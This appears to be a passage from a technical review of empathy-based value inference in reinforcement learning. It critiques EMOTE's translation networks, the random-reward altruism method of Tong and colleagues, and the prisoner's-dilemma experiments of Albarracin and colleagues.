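The 2023 version of the paper includes two hand-coded translations, both of which swap the colours of the pellets. The first leaves the button visible, while the second replaces it with bare floor because the other agent cannot press it. Comparing them tests a correction for this difference in ability. With the button visible, the learning agent's network may assign a place a value based partly on the chance to press the button, just as the household robot overvalued the closed bedroom because it could open the door. Hiding the button removes the option of pressing it from the imagined future.

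Both translations led to less harm than EMOTE in the adversarial games, and to the inference that the other agent strongly dislikes being harmed. Senadeera and colleagues discuss the two together and draw no conclusion about whether hiding the button helped. The 2024 version includes only the hidden-button translation. They also describe the translations inconsistently, saying in one place that the number showing who can do harm stays the same and in another that hand-coded rules reverse it. If the rules did reverse it, that could explain much of the low harm.

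EMOTE learned part of this correction on its own, since the button usually disappeared from its translations in the adversarial games. It could do this because the missing ability was tied to one object, which the other agent ignored. Clumsiness and fragility aren't tied to a single object that the network could erase. To translate the ledge for a clumsy robot, the imagination network would have to draw a place that is as dangerous for a sure-footed robot as the ledge is for a clumsy one, and the room may not contain such a place.

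The hand-coded translation did worse than EMOTE at opening the door in the second assistive game, with a rate of 0.19 compared with 0.40 and 0.38. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that this comes from the learning agent's experience. EMOTE turned the learning agent's pellets into floor, which the agent had seen constantly, while the hand-coded translation turned them into the other agent's pellets, which it had seen less often and probably valued less accurately. The intervals overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance.

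### Does EMOTE find a unique reward?

Observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions. An agent that walks from A to B may be attracted to B or trying to get away from A. Senadeera and colleagues claim that EMOTE still infers a unique reward function. They argue that every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, and that EMOTE takes the other agent's Q-function from the learning agent's own network, which settles as training converges.

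Matching the other agent's actions does not determine the Q-function, even though the Q-function, once known, determines the reward. Suppose the food is worth 30 to one cat and 3 to another. Both cats walk to the bowl, the imagination network replaces the bowl with a charger, and EMOTE values the food at 10 for both. Even for a single cat, several translations can predict the same move. The robot goes left whether the charger is one or two steps to the left, but its first move is worth 10 if the charger is one step away and 9 if it is two.

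The loss selects whichever such translation is closest to the original view. This is reasonable, but it adds no evidence about the cat. The size of the rewards comes from an assumption that Senadeera and colleagues state openly. They call two agents analogous if, for everything one values, there is something the other values to a similar degree. If that holds, the bowl must be worth about as much to the cat as the charger is to the robot. If it does not, EMOTE still produces a number, and watching the cat's movements may not reveal the error.

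The EMOTE paper's own results also count against the inferred rewards being strictly unique. In the assistive games, the two forms of EMOTE both inferred a positive reward for the other agent's pellets, but in different amounts. The experiments better support a weaker claim, that the inferred rewards are consistent. EMOTE's rewards were similar in both assistive layouts, whereas the Sympathy method's reward for opening the door changed sign. This consistency helps an agent that has to add another agent's rewards to its own, even if the common scale is only assumed.

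### Limits and the missing comparison

Senadeera and colleagues expect EMOTE to work for competing footballers, or for two cleaning robots where one vacuums and the other mops. They expect it to fail in two cases. If the other agent's goals are more varied than the learning agent's, the translation will be too crude, because the learning agent's network represents too few kinds of value. If the agents' goals have little in common, as when one collects objects and the other explores, there may be nothing suitable to translate into.

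The other agent must also follow a fixed policy, and the problem of taking the cat's point of view remains. Each additional agent needs its own imagination network. According to the 2023 version, training can also be unstable because the two parts of the loss conflict and can't both reach zero.

None of the experiments compares EMOTE with Empathic DQN. Senadeera and colleagues did not test EMOTE in the 2019 experiments because the other agents there move randomly. They also did not run Empathic DQN in their own games, and random movement doesn't explain that omission, since Empathic DQN doesn't use the other agent's choices.

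EMOTE itself offered a close substitute. At δ = 1, the imagination network only has to copy the other agent's view, so the learning agent values that view as if it were its own, as in Empathic DQN. The published comparisons don't include a run at δ = 1. Comparing one with the other settings would have measured how much the translation improves on plain self-substitution, with the rest of the training unchanged.

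### Values learned from random rewards

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use random reward functions, rather than observations of the human, to avoid projecting the robot's goals onto the human. They reject IRL as too complex and slow. Their program creates each reward function by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, then learns a Q-function for it from the robot's own movements. It averages over these Q-functions to estimate how much better or worse an action leaves the human than if the robot had done nothing. The robot receives this average as an extra reward.

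Because the rewards are random, the average mostly reflects how much an agent can still do from a given place. An agent that can move around can reach whichever states happen to have high rewards, while an agent stuck in a vat cannot. Being trapped therefore gets a low estimate whatever the human wants. In the charger example, the random rewards would favour neither the charger nor the food bowl on average, so the robot would no longer push the cat toward the charger, but it would have no reason to feed the cat either.

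Differences in ability still cause errors, because the Q-functions come from the robot's own movements. A robot that would be destroyed by water would still try to keep the duck out of the pond. Another weakness is that the update rule never lowers a Q-value. This does no harm in the vat experiments, where actions have predictable results. But if a robot sometimes fell while crossing a ledge, its Q-values would reflect the successful crossings and not the falls.

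Tong and colleagues measured how often the robot freed the trapped human and how many vats it left intact. In the four layouts with a human, the robot trained with the complete method freed the human in at least 99.5% of episodes. When they removed the empathy reward but kept a penalty for side effects, rescues fell to 0.3% or less, which shows that the empathy reward caused the rescues. The human in these experiments has no rewards and never moves, so the results cannot show how well the random-reward values match what another agent wants.

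### Better prediction without more concern

The active-inference model of Albarracin and colleagues, first posted in February 2026, separates predicting another agent from giving weight to its welfare. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. The learning agent knows this payoff table and takes the other agent's values directly from it. From the other agent's moves, it infers how readily that agent cooperates, how strongly it responds to earlier moves and how much weight it gives to others.

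Albarracin and colleagues measured how often both agents cooperated and how much one gained at the other's expense. Two agents that gave no weight to each other's payoffs never cooperated in the same round, even when they learned to predict each other. When both gave 60% of the weight to the other's payoff, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning about the partner helped most when the agent was close to switching between defecting and cooperating. When an agent gave 40% of the weight to a cooperative partner's payoff, this learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%.

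The payoffs explain why prediction made so little difference to the more considerate agents. If an agent puts 60% of the weight on the other agent's payoff, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting is worth 1. The agent should therefore cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. When Albarracin and colleagues paired it with a selfish agent, it kept cooperating and earned about 5 points less per round. It could recognize that its partner was exploiting it, but because its weights were fixed, it still valued cooperating more than defecting.

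A weight that depends on the situation, as in the Sympathy framework, might solve this. If that formula were applied to a single round and the agent predicted its partner's move correctly, cooperating with a defector would make ρ equal 1, because it would leave the partner much better off. At the recommended *c* = 1, β would rise only to 0.73, and cooperating would be worth 0.27 × 5 = 1.35, compared with 1 for defecting. With *c* above about 1.4, β would exceed 0.8 and the agent would defect. It would still cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting would leave the partner much worse off and shift most of the weight to the partner. Neither group has tested this combination.
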